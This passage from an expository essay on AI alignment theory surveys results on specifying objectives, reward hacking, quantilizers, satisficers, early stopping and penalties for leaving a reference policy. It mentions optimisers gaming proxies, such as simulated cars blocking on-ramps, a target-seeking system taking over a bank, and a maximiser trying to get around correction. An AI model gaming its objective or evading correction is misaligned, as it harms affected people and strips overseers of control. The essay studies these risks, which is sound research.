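The left-hand side is the *mutual information* between the goal and the proxy, which measures how many bits the proxy reveals about the goal. If the designers send the agent a message of fixed length and the agent builds its proxy from that, the message must be at least this long. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one of which lands heads with probability V† and the other with probability b:

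D(V† ‖ b) = V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))

The theorem assumes that the true scores of outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. It also assumes the proxy contains no information about the environment except through the true goal.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a special case. Every outcome is either safe, with a true score of 1, or unsafe, with a score of 0. A small fraction s of outcomes are safe, and only one outcome in L is attainable.

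1. Give each outcome a random label from 1 to L. After the designers have fixed the proxy, the environment picks one label at random, and only outcomes with that label are attainable.
2. The agent picks the outcome with that label that scores highest on the proxy. The proxy therefore has a favourite outcome for each label, and the designers don't know which of these favourites will matter.
3. For the expected true score to reach V†, the favourites must be safe with an average probability of at least V†. If the proxy contained no information about the goal, each would be safe with probability s.
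4. Raising that probability from s to V† takes at least D(V† ‖ s) bits for one label. Because the scores are independent, information about outcomes with one label says nothing about the others.
5. The designers must therefore pay this cost L times. They can't reduce the total by concentrating on a few labels, because the cost rises faster and faster as the probability of safety increases.

Identifying one safe outcome might be easy, but the designers need to identify safe outcomes for every situation the agent might face.

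### How big the bound is

Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. They do not put numbers into the formula. The table shows its results for a safety threshold of 0.5, using values chosen only for illustration.

| Baseline b | Attainability p | Least information needed |
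|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 5 bits |
| 0.4 | 1 in a billion | 4 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 290 terabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10²¹ | 290 million terabytes |

In the third row, D is about 2.33 bits, so the bound is about 2.3 billion bits. That would fit on a phone, so an attainability of one in a billion isn't enough to make the specification prohibitively long. But a human rater's choice between two answers reveals at most one bit, so collecting that much from ratings would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons, nearly 8,000 times as many as the 300,000 that Aouad and colleagues used.

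The bound depends much less on the baseline, b, than on attainability, p. Making b ten thousand times smaller increases the bound only about fourfold, while making p a million times smaller increases it a millionfold. For D alone to reach a terabyte, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

The estimate in terabytes is doubtful. Describing one particular outcome may well take terabytes, but the formula depends on how hard it is to find *any* safe outcome. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, finding one takes about 40 bits. Safe outcomes could be far rarer than this if most conceivable records are meaningless noise, like Minecraft worlds made of random blocks. But then a short rule that rejected noise would eliminate nearly all the bad outcomes, and the theorem assumes that no such rule exists.

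### When outcomes resemble one another

Independence is the hardest assumption to accept. It means that an agent that learns how much people would hate one blackout learns nothing about how much they would hate an almost identical one a minute later.

Suppose the record of each outcome includes 30 coin tosses that the agent can't influence and nobody cares about. So no single record can have an attainability above about one in a billion. With 70 tosses, the formula gives a bound of more than 300 million terabytes, even though human preferences are no more complicated. The theorem doesn't apply here, because records that differ only in the tosses have the same value, but the example shows how irrelevant detail can inflate the bound.

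Marklund and colleagues address this in a second theorem, which divides outcomes into known groups, or *cells*. All outcomes in a cell have the same true score, and the scores of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that the bound could still be huge. If the environment is deterministic and all outcomes in a cell are equally attainable, reaching the cell is no easier than reaching one particular outcome in it.

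The coin tosses violate that condition. In any given environment the coins land one way, so only one of the billion or so sequences is attainable, but the agent is certain to end up somewhere in the cell that contains them all. The bound drops from billions of bits to about two. It therefore matters whether a capable agent can reliably reach some broad kind of acceptable outcome, perhaps "the grid keeps running and nothing else changes much". If the bound is low, this theorem no longer rules out that a short description of such an outcome would be safe, but a perfect maximiser might still satisfy the description in a way nobody intended.

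*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) supports the idea that structure makes preferences learnable. It defines an "alignment dimension", which is roughly infinite when a class of reward functions allows every possible pattern of preferences over arbitrarily many pairs of answers. No method can learn such a class from comparisons. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, but nobody has measured how regular they are over the strange outcomes a superintelligence could reach.

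The assumption that the true goal is unrelated to what is attainable is also questionable. Marklund and colleagues point out in their November paper that people want oxygen because they evolved on a planet that has it. People's desires partly fit the outcomes available to them, so attainable outcomes may be better than random ones even before the designers specify anything.

### When the designers can wait

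The multiplier 1/p arises because the designers fix the objective before anyone knows what the agent will face. In the special case above, if they could wait to learn the environment's label and then give the agent a proxy for that label alone, they would need only about 2.3 bits for that deployment instead of 2.3 billion. Similarly, homeowners who leave a house-sitter their phone number don't have to write instructions for most emergencies.

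Marklund and colleagues say that fixing a proxy in advance is "clearly not optimal". They suggest that designers could give feedback while the agent acts, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn what people want from the environment. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly argues that the weakness lies in *closed* specifications, which nobody can revise, rather than in the aim of alignment itself. The theorem therefore supports a claim about fixed objectives. It doesn't rule out safe superintelligence under objectives that people keep correcting, but it also doesn't show that a powerful agent would accept the corrections.

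Continued communication can be expensive too. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers humans and AI agents who cooperate honestly and have unlimited computing power, but who start with different beliefs. They exchange messages until, with high probability, they roughly agree on how good each task's outcome is expected to be. Nayebi proves that for one human, one AI and one task, the number of messages needed grows no faster than

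D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where D is now the number of possible states of the task, ε is the disagreement they will tolerate and δ is the permitted chance of failure. A task described by 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion states, so even this guarantee may be useless in practice. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, under which the cost becomes unavoidable if the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. As with the specification theorem, the obvious way out is to avoid treating every state separately, and Nayebi identifies this as one of the conditions that would make alignment more feasible.

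### What a model already knows about people

Before developers give a language model an objective, they train it to predict huge amounts of human writing, a stage called *pretraining*. This gives the model a great deal of information about what people enjoy, fear and regret. Whether this information counts towards the required bits depends on whose uncertainty the theorem's probabilities represent.

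The March paper describes the true goal as unknown to the agent. If the probabilities are those of an agent that has already been pretrained, the designers need to supply only what it didn't learn in pretraining. But independence is then even harder to believe, because an agent that knows a lot about people can work out that someone who dreads one kind of blackout will dread a similar one.

In their follow-up, Marklund and colleagues prefer to treat the probabilities as the designers' uncertainty before they have worked out how to write their preferences down. On this reading, information from human writing does count once it reaches the proxy, but the designers get it with little effort because other people have already done the writing. Ten terabytes of text is about 34,000 times the size of the 0.3 gigabytes in the example. The comparison is generous, since most of that text has little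 to do with human preferences, but it makes a bound of 0.3 gigabytes look achievable, while a bound of 290 million terabytes would remain far out of reach.

Text also describes how the world works, so a proxy learned from it could contain information about the environment that doesn't come through the true goal, which the theorem assumes doesn't happen. Even so, pretraining doesn't necessarily make a proxy safe. The theorem concerns only the information in the objective, and a system can know what people want while maximising something else.

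The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its proxy, however strange that policy is. Marklund and colleagues drop this assumption in Goldilocks' Law, their result on limited optimisation. They also leave open whether the bound applies to systems that developers stop training before release, because these systems aren't explicitly maximising anything.

### One misjudged state

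The specification theorem concerns expected performance, which falls below the threshold if the designers supply too little information. Some individual proxies may still turn out well. In a paper from July 2026, revised in August, Cross and colleagues ask whether a proxy can pass a demanding test and still be catastrophic, meaning that optimising it without limit leads to the worst possible state.

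In the simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and people value each one between 0 and 1. Researchers can guarantee that the agent's values differ from people's in no more than a fraction β of the states. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy this guarantee exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of states, which means the guarantee allows an error about at least one state. The proof is to change the worst state's score to 1 and leave the other scores unchanged.

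If some states are perfect (worth exactly 1) and people's values take at least three different levels, a proxy can be catastrophic only if it assigns the wrong value to every perfect state as well as to the worst state. The more outcomes people would be completely happy with, the more error the test can allow.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the first result with a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People want both trains to go straight. Turning one train causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash.

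| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings, and a maximiser with these values will crash the trains.

In a world that varies continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough. Even if researchers check that the agent's values are almost always within a tiny margin of people's, some catastrophic proxy will still pass. One example is the true values with a spike added at the worst state. If the spike is narrow enough, sampling will hardly ever find it, but unlimited optimisation will.

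Cross and colleagues also study proxies that include everything people care about but make the wrong trade-offs between them. Within a bounded set of possible states, they consider those where improving any feature means giving up some of another. If people hate one of these states, some proxy of this kind leads to it. For example, a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still serve as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers.

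### From possible to typical

Even if a catastrophic proxy exists, people may be unlikely to build it. At the railway junction, suppose an error replaces the score of one of the four settings, chosen at random, with a random number between 0 and 1. The agent will crash the trains only if the error hits the crash setting (a one in four chance) and the new score is above 0.9 (a one in ten chance), so the trains crash one time in forty. The average value to people is about 0.83, compared with 0.9 for a perfect proxy and 0.5 for setting the switches at random.

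The trade-off proxies are similar. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty from the previous section, the optimiser did terrible damage when the proxy left beauty out and beauty could fall to −10. Optimising a proxy that gives beauty a fixed positive weight can do the same damage, but only if that weight is less than about one twenty-thousandth of the correct weight.

Cross and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, conceding that the spiked proxy "is not particularly natural". With a strict test, they expect that "the most natural proxies will be well-aligned with humanity". Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy. They suggest assuming that training favours simple functions, but note that one can make any given function look as simple or complicated as one likes by choosing the language used to describe it.

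But the odds can become much worse in a larger world. A junction with 20 switches has just over a million settings. Suppose the best is again worth 0.9 to people, and random errors of the same kind affect one setting in a thousand. About a thousand settings will have the wrong score, and about a hundred of those will score above 0.9. A maximiser will almost certainly choose one of these hundred, and the true value of its choice will be that of a setting picked at random. If most random settings cause a crash, a crash is the typical result, even though the proxy scores 99.9% of settings correctly.

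This result depends on the errors being unrelated to how good a setting is. A trained proxy's errors might instead follow a pattern. If the proxy mostly confused good settings with slightly better ones, searching through a million settings would do little harm. The existence theorems can't establish which kind of error to expect, and we would need to know that for every proxy designers might realistically produce to reach the strong impossibility conclusion.

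### Why unhackable proxies are so rare

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for a stronger guarantee. They call a proxy and a true goal *hackable* if the proxy ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true goal. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy score can never make the true score worse.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would rather have the other two cleaned.

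This kind of safe simplification disappears once the robot can choose among all policies, including random ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy must then either rank every policy exactly as the true goal does or be *trivial*, giving them all the same score. The argument is simplest for policies that can begin with a random choice and stick to it:

1. Suppose the proxy and the goal are unhackable and neither is trivial. Some policy is then best for both, and another is worst for both.
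2. Mix the two by following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ increases from 0 to 1, both scores rise steadily.
3. Take any other policy. One value of λ gives a mixture with the same true score, and one gives a mixture with the same proxy score.
4. If these two values differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one score and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable.
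5. The two values must therefore always be equal, so the proxy and the goal rank all policies identically.

A different proof covers policies that can't remember an initial choice. It applies to any set that contains some policy and all the small variations on it. The set of policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy is one such set, so the proof still applies if we consider only those policies.

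The theorem has few conditions, but its conclusion is weak because a single reversal makes a pair hackable, even if the difference is negligible or optimisation would never find it. A dishwashing robot's pair of objectives might count as hackable because some way of washing dishes badly would also solve climate change, though Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the robot is very unlikely to find it. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

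Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true goal under some reference policy is hackable only if maximising it gives a worse true score than the reference policy does. The 2025 paper includes a proof that its method for repairing a proxy with feedback prevents this. Hacking is therefore almost unavoidable under the first definition but preventable under the second, at least when the paper's assumptions hold.

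Skalse and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for finite sets of policies, where a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true goal always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) corrects this slightly, showing that the theorem must exclude the case where all the policies' *visit counts* lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Under any reward function, the score must therefore rise along the line, fall along it or stay constant, which makes a partial simplification impossible.

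The May paper extends the impossibility result to errors in an agent's *world model*, which predicts the effects of its actions. Suppose an agent has the right objective but plans with a slightly inaccurate world model. Over the same large sets of policies, if the model's ranking of policies differs from the true one and neither ranking is trivial, the model will rank some worse policy above a better one. The proof compares the direction of steepest improvement under each ranking. If the two directions differ anywhere, some small change to the policy looks like an improvement but does harm. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies guarantees a way to avoid this problem for reward functions, but not for world models.

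If designers can tolerate small mistakes, however, there is a distance over which planning is safe. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities. The model and reality will never disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions, as long as the agent's effective planning horizon, in steps, is no longer than

H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

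With a prediction error of 1% and a tolerance of one step's full reward, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon to 101 steps.

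## The reply that optimisation can be limited

The theorems that predict catastrophe describe systems that maximise a proxy. One reply is that designers can stop short of the maximum. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, performance on the true goal rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased, so a system that stopped near the peak would do better than both an unoptimised system and a maximiser. Limiting optimisation only helps if designers can find a stopping point without being able to measure the true goal, and if a system that stops there is still useful.

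### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her results, gives the example of a maximiser designed to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would instead take the trades a human might make, weighted by how likely a human is to make them, and pick at random from the top fraction q by expected profit. Crashing the market might be more profitable than any ordinary trade, but if humans almost never trade that way, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

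Taylor's main result is that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and let c(a) be the harm it does that the proxy fails to count. The proof is short:

1. The top fraction q of actions has a total base probability of q. The quantilizer picks only from these, so it picks each one with probability D(a)/q and never picks any other.
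2. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.
3. Expected harm is the sum of c(a) times the probability of a. No term in the sum has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, so the total hasn't either.

The proof assumes nothing about harm except that it can't be negative, so the guarantee holds even if the most harmful actions are the ones with the highest proxy scores. A maximiser has no such guarantee, because it can put all its probability on an action that the base distribution almost never produces.

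Suppose one base action in a million is disastrous. The table shows the highest risk that the guarantee allows. It also shows how much a quantilizer gains on the proxy if proxy scores are normally distributed under the base distribution.

| q | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the base average | Highest risk per decision | Highest risk over 1,000 independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
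| 100% (copying the base distribution) | 0 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 4.95 | no limit | no limit |

Mild optimisation brings most of the benefit with little of the danger, at least when scores are normally distributed. Moving from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.7 of a standard deviation to the proxy score but multiplies the permitted risk per decision by ten.

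A quantilizer also gets the highest proxy score of any method with the same guarantee. A method that picked some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does would break the limit if that action were the only harmful one. Every method with the guarantee must therefore obey this cap on each action, and the score is highest when the top-scoring actions are picked as often as the cap allows, which is how a quantilizer picks them.

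In the previous section's example of a railway junction with 20 switches, the proxy was wrong about one setting in a thousand, and a maximiser almost certainly chose one of these. If we count choosing a wrongly scored setting as the harm, a 1% quantilizer that starts from an even spread over all the settings does this at most one time in ten. If at least 1% of the settings are good, it will usually choose a good one.

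Best-of-n sampling is similar to quantilization, since picking the best of n samples can't make any action more than n times as likely as before. With n = 100, it has the same guarantee as a 1% quantilizer. But it requires fresh samples for every decision, and training a network to behave like a quantilizer without them is harder. In a discussion of risk-averse AI in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a contributor called training a quantilizer an open problem.

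### Long plans

The 9.5% figure in the table assumes that a single bad decision is enough to cause a disaster. If a disaster takes several steps, a quantilizer can do much worse than the base distribution. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and people take each of them one time in a thousand. They would take all three about once in a billion attempts. A system that quantilizes each step separately at 1% might take each action one time in ten, and all three one time in a thousand. The disaster would then be a million times as likely, even though no single action became more than a hundred times as likely.

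Quantilizing the whole plan avoids this. The system would rank complete three-step plans and pick from the top 1%, so the disastrous plan would have a probability of at most one in ten million. But the proxy then has much less influence on the choice, because even over a thousand steps the system would pick from the best 1% of complete plans, which may be only slightly better than what people already do. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

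### Where the base distribution would come from

Human behaviour is a natural base distribution for tasks that people can do, but it is much less useful for tasks they can't, because the cap on how much a quantilizer can raise an action's probability applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If a person acting as usual has a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a cure for some disease, a 1% quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-billion chance.

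Let s be the probability that the base distribution succeeds at a task, and d the probability that it causes a disaster. To have a good chance of success, the quantilizer needs q to be about as small as s. The guarantee then limits the risk of disaster only to d/s, so the limit depends on how rare disasters are compared with successes. If people succeed one time in a thousand and cause a disaster one time in ten million, the risk is at most one in 10,000. If they succeed one time in a trillion, keeping the same limit requires that they cause a disaster at most one time in 10¹⁶.

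Nobody could check a rate like that by observation, because it would take about three million trials without a disaster to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. The true risk may be far lower than the limit, since many disastrous actions will score badly on the proxy and be excluded. But relying on that lower risk means trusting the proxy, and the argument for quantilizing was that we shouldn't have to.

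A language model trained to imitate human writing is the most practical base distribution, because developers can sample from it as often as they like. It also covers far more than any one person's behaviour. But human writing includes sabotage, fraud and instructions for both, and a model that imitates it can go wrong in ways that no human would. Developers would therefore have to measure the model's disaster rate rather than assume that it matches the rate for careful people.

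Another idea is to optimise in stages, using each tested system as the base distribution for the next. The guarantee gets weaker at every stage. Three rounds at 1% could make harmful actions up to a million times as likely as they were at the start. Testing between rounds could show that the real rate is much lower, but only for disasters common enough to turn up in tests.

Designers could also split a superhuman task into steps that people can do and check. This keeps each step close to familiar behaviour, though the risks still add up over the steps. It works only for tasks that can be split this way.

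### Accepting good enough

A *satisficer* looks simpler, since it needs no base distribution and accepts any option above a threshold. Suppose a charity tells a system to raise at least £1 million. An appeal to donors would meet that threshold, but so would emptying other people's bank accounts, and the instruction gives the system no reason to prefer the appeal.

The charity might add that success should be as likely as possible. If the appeal works 95% of the time and taking over a bank works 99.9% of the time, the system will take over the bank. It no longer aims to raise more than £1 million, but it now maximises the probability of reaching that amount, which it can always increase slightly.

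A third difficulty is that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do the job, since maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing over to a maximiser is very unlikely under its base distribution. That was easier to assume in 2015, before people routinely handed work to AI agents. It might not be so unlikely under a base distribution copied from present-day behaviour.

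Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that designs agents to meet targets instead of maximising anything. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects the project's results. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) describes the basic design, in which an agent aims for an expected total exactly equal to a target, called an aspiration. A satisficer with a target of £1 million could still raise as much money as possible, whereas an agent with an aspiration of £1 million would miss its target if its expected total were £2 million.

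The agent meets its target on average by choosing randomly between actions. If one kind of appeal would raise £600,000 on average and another £1.4 million, choosing each half the time gives an expected total of £1 million. When an action takes several steps to play out, the agent sets a new target for each situation it might reach, so that the new targets average out to the original. Heitzig and his co-authors proved that this method meets any feasible target.

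An exact target removes the reward for going further, but an agent could still meet it by stealing exactly £1 million. The series therefore treats safety criteria separately, as a way of choosing among the many plans that satisfy the aspiration. This seems right, but it moves much of the difficulty into those criteria. If the agent picks the plan that scores highest on a measure of safety, it is maximising another proxy, though only among plans that satisfy the aspiration. An agent that tried to make its expected total as close to the target as possible, in a world it didn't fully understand, could also endlessly seek more certainty, as the satisficer does.

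There is little experimental evidence so far. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a report on a two-month internship that Heitzig supervised, describes adapting two standard learning algorithms to aim for an exact expected gain. The preliminary results were promising for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, but fell short in more complex settings.

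### Goldilocks' Law

These designs show that an agent can do less than maximise its objective. Marklund and colleagues asked whether optimising less can make a poor proxy useful, and proved a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law.

Their agent starts from a uniform distribution over the policies that do best when nobody knows anything about the environment or the goal. It then shifts towards policies with high expected proxy scores, but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from its starting distribution. The pressure λ sets the weight of the proxy score relative to the penalty. The result has the same form as the Boltzmann optimiser from the first section.

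The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. Under these assumptions, however few bits the designers can provide about the true goal, there is a proxy within that limit and a λ above zero for which the agent beats the contemporary value. The contemporary value is the best that a policy chosen without knowing the true goal can do.

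To prove this, Marklund and colleagues build a proxy by shrinking the true goal and burying it in random noise:

M = ηG + noise

A small enough η keeps the information in the proxy below any given budget. As λ increases from zero, true value at first rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so sufficiently weak optimisation must increase true value.

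Limiting optimisation may not help much. Suppose one policy leads to an outcome worth 1, another leads to an outcome worth 0, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random is worth 0.5 on average. If the proxy weights the goal by η = 0.1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, it contains less than a hundredth of a bit about the goal. Even an agent that always takes the outcome with the higher proxy score then finds the better policy only about 53% of the time.

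Full optimisation pressure does no harm in this example. Goldilocks' Law covers only the first rise in the curve, while the fall follows from the specification theorem, which has its own conditions. The law also doesn't guarantee a gain from whatever proxy designers have, because its proof uses a proxy constructed from the true goal. Most importantly, it gives no way to find the right λ without measuring the true goal.

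### Stopping training early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) require only a limit on how wrong the proxy can be, rather than knowledge of the true goal. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. Together these points form a solid with flat faces, and every reward function has a direction in which its score rises fastest. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true goal's direction measures how wrong the proxy is.

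The solid can be pictured as a field with straight walls, where the proxy score rises towards the east and the true goal towards the north-east, so that θ is 45°. Training starts in the middle of the field and heads east. Every 100 metres brings 71 metres of progress to the north-east, so the true goal improves as well. Then the path meets a wall that runs 10° east of due south. Every 100 metres along the wall still gains 17 metres to the east, so training continues, but it loses 57 metres on the true goal.

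In this model, performance on the true goal always improves at first if θ is below 90°. It can start to fall only when the path hits a wall and turns, and each new wall is another point where a fall can start.

Designers don't know the direction of the true goal, but suppose they know that it lies within θ of the proxy's. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it could lower the true goal once φ + θ exceeds 90°. This happens when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the gain on a straight course. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop at that point. In the field, the threshold is 71 metres in every 100, so training stops at the wall. On the steepest route, the gain per unit of distance can only shrink, so going further never becomes safe again. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the stopping point has the best worst case of any point on such a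 route.

The rule is cautious because θ doesn't show which side of the proxy the true goal lies on. If the true goal rose towards the south-east, θ would still be 45°, but following the wall would gain 82 metres for every 100 travelled. Training would stop at the wall anyway, so that gain would be lost.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in thousands of small simulated worlds, such as grids with rewards at random places, using proxies at various distances from the true goal. The true score rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true goal. The 19.3% is not an estimate for real systems, because the goals and proxies were random rather than designed.

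The result depends on the value of θ that the designers supply. Too large a value sacrifices reward but is safe, while too small a value can be as bad as optimising without any limit. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expensive expert judgements. This is reasonable for behaviour that experts can judge, but they can't reliably judge plans that only a superintelligence would think of, which is the same problem that made the proxy necessary.

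### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers already limit optimisation when they train language models on human feedback. They subtract a penalty from the reward if the model moves too far from its starting point, and usually measure the distance by KL divergence. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out when such a penalty protects the true goal.

They start from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and assume that the proxy and the true goal have a correlation of r, above zero, over the situations that arise under it. They then proved that for any new policy that stays within those situations,

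gain in G ≥ (1/r) × [gain in M − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the score under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of the new policy's visit count for each situation divided by the reference policy's, minus one.

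For example, suppose r is 0.8. A policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation with a χ² of 1 must raise the true goal by at least half a standard deviation. A policy that raises the proxy by two standard deviations with a χ² of 16 has moved too far for the formula to guarantee any improvement, and the true goal could fall by as much as half a standard deviation.

The formula also gives the correlation r needed to guarantee that a quantilizer beats its base distribution. A 1% quantilizer makes each of its actions 100 times as likely as the base distribution does, so its χ² is 99. If proxy scores are normally distributed, as in the earlier table, r must be above 0.96. This threshold rises as the system optimises harder, from 0.81 for a 10% quantilizer to 0.994 for a 0.1% quantilizer.

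This is the worst case, and ordinary cases can be much better. If the proxy and the true goal are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, a 1% quantilizer gains about 2.1 standard deviations on the true goal, while the formula allows a loss of about 4.1. The difference comes entirely from how the proxy errs far from ordinary behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend changing the usual penalty in two ways. First, it should compare the situations that policies reach instead of the actions they take, because small changes in action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the reference policy, but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that acts over many steps.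 Second, the penalty should use χ² instead of KL divergence, which grows too slowly for behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows. A KL penalty can also fail if very large errors in the proxy aren't rare enough.

They tested the new penalty on five tasks. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the penalty for it was very large. The table shows scores on the true goal, where higher is better.

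| Task | Reference policy | Proxy optimised without a penalty | Proxy optimised with the χ² penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

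In every task, unlimited optimisation did worse than the reference policy and penalised optimisation did better. If training on the true goal counts as 100% of the possible improvement, penalised optimisation achieved about 85% in the traffic and glucose tasks but only 11% in pandemic control.

These results slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they use whichever penalty strength gave the best true score, and developers normally can't see the true score. The theory suggests setting the strength to the proxy's standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, a 2026 follow-up, also uses this strength. To find r, developers need to score at least some ordinary behaviour by the true goal. This is much easier than scoring the strange behaviour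 a maximiser might produce, which is probably the best argument for this approach.

### What a limited system gives up

The main objection is that all these methods keep the system close to something familiar, which conflicts with the reason for building a superintelligence. Marklund and colleagues write that its great promise lies in doing things that humans do not know how to do. An objective that scores outcomes lets designers reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. If the cure requires a plan that no person would come up with, a limit that rules out strange plans will also rule out the cure.

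The pandemic result is a small example of this. Training on the true goal did far better than the reference policy, but the penalised system achieved little of that improvement. The good policies were probably too far from the reference policy to reach under the penalty. In the glucose task, much of the possible improvement seems to have been available close to the reference policy. We should expect limits on optimisation to prevent the most improvement where the reference policy is furthest from the best one, which is where superintelligence is supposed to help.

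The theorems don't determine how large the loss would be. Karwowski and colleagues proved an upper limit on it for the steepest route. The limit is the width of the set of policies minus cos θ times the distance between the starting and stopping points. If the set is 10 units wide and training has covered 6 of them, the limit is 4 even for a perfect proxy, for which cos θ is 1, so it is a poor guide to the actual loss. Laidlaw and colleagues found that guaranteeing any improvement is difficult in general, although a system can always avoid doing worse than the reference policy by keeping to it.

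One answer to the objection is that a system can be superhuman without making strange plans. A program that imitated skilled engineers, but worked a thousand times faster and in many copies, could outperform any human team without optimising the proxy any harder. But it would also make many more decisions. If one in a million is disastrous, a billion decisions will produce about a thousand disasters, so a base distribution that is safe enough for one person may not be safe enough for a system on this scale.

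A second answer is that many valuable tasks are hard, but human experts occasionally succeed at them. If experts succeed at a task one time in a thousand, a 0.1% quantilizer might succeed most of the time, at a risk that could be acceptable if disasters are rare enough. Finding a software flaw or a promising drug candidate might be such a task. The strong impossibility conclusion follows only if every system more capable than humans must optimise the proxy so hard that performance on the true goal collapses, and none of these results implies that.

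Cross and colleagues see another advantage in systems that aren't maximisers. If people discover that the objective is wrong, they may find a quantilizer easier to control or redirect than a maximiser, which could try to get around the correction. Designers would then not have to get the limit right the first time, as long as the system lets them change it.

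## The reply that objectives can be cautious and correctable

Quantilizers and early stopping limit how hard a system optimises its objective. Another reply is to change the objective, so that the system treats its proxy as uncertain evidence about the true goal and has less reason to push the proxy to extremes. The best-known version is Russell's proposal to build machines that are uncertain about what people want.

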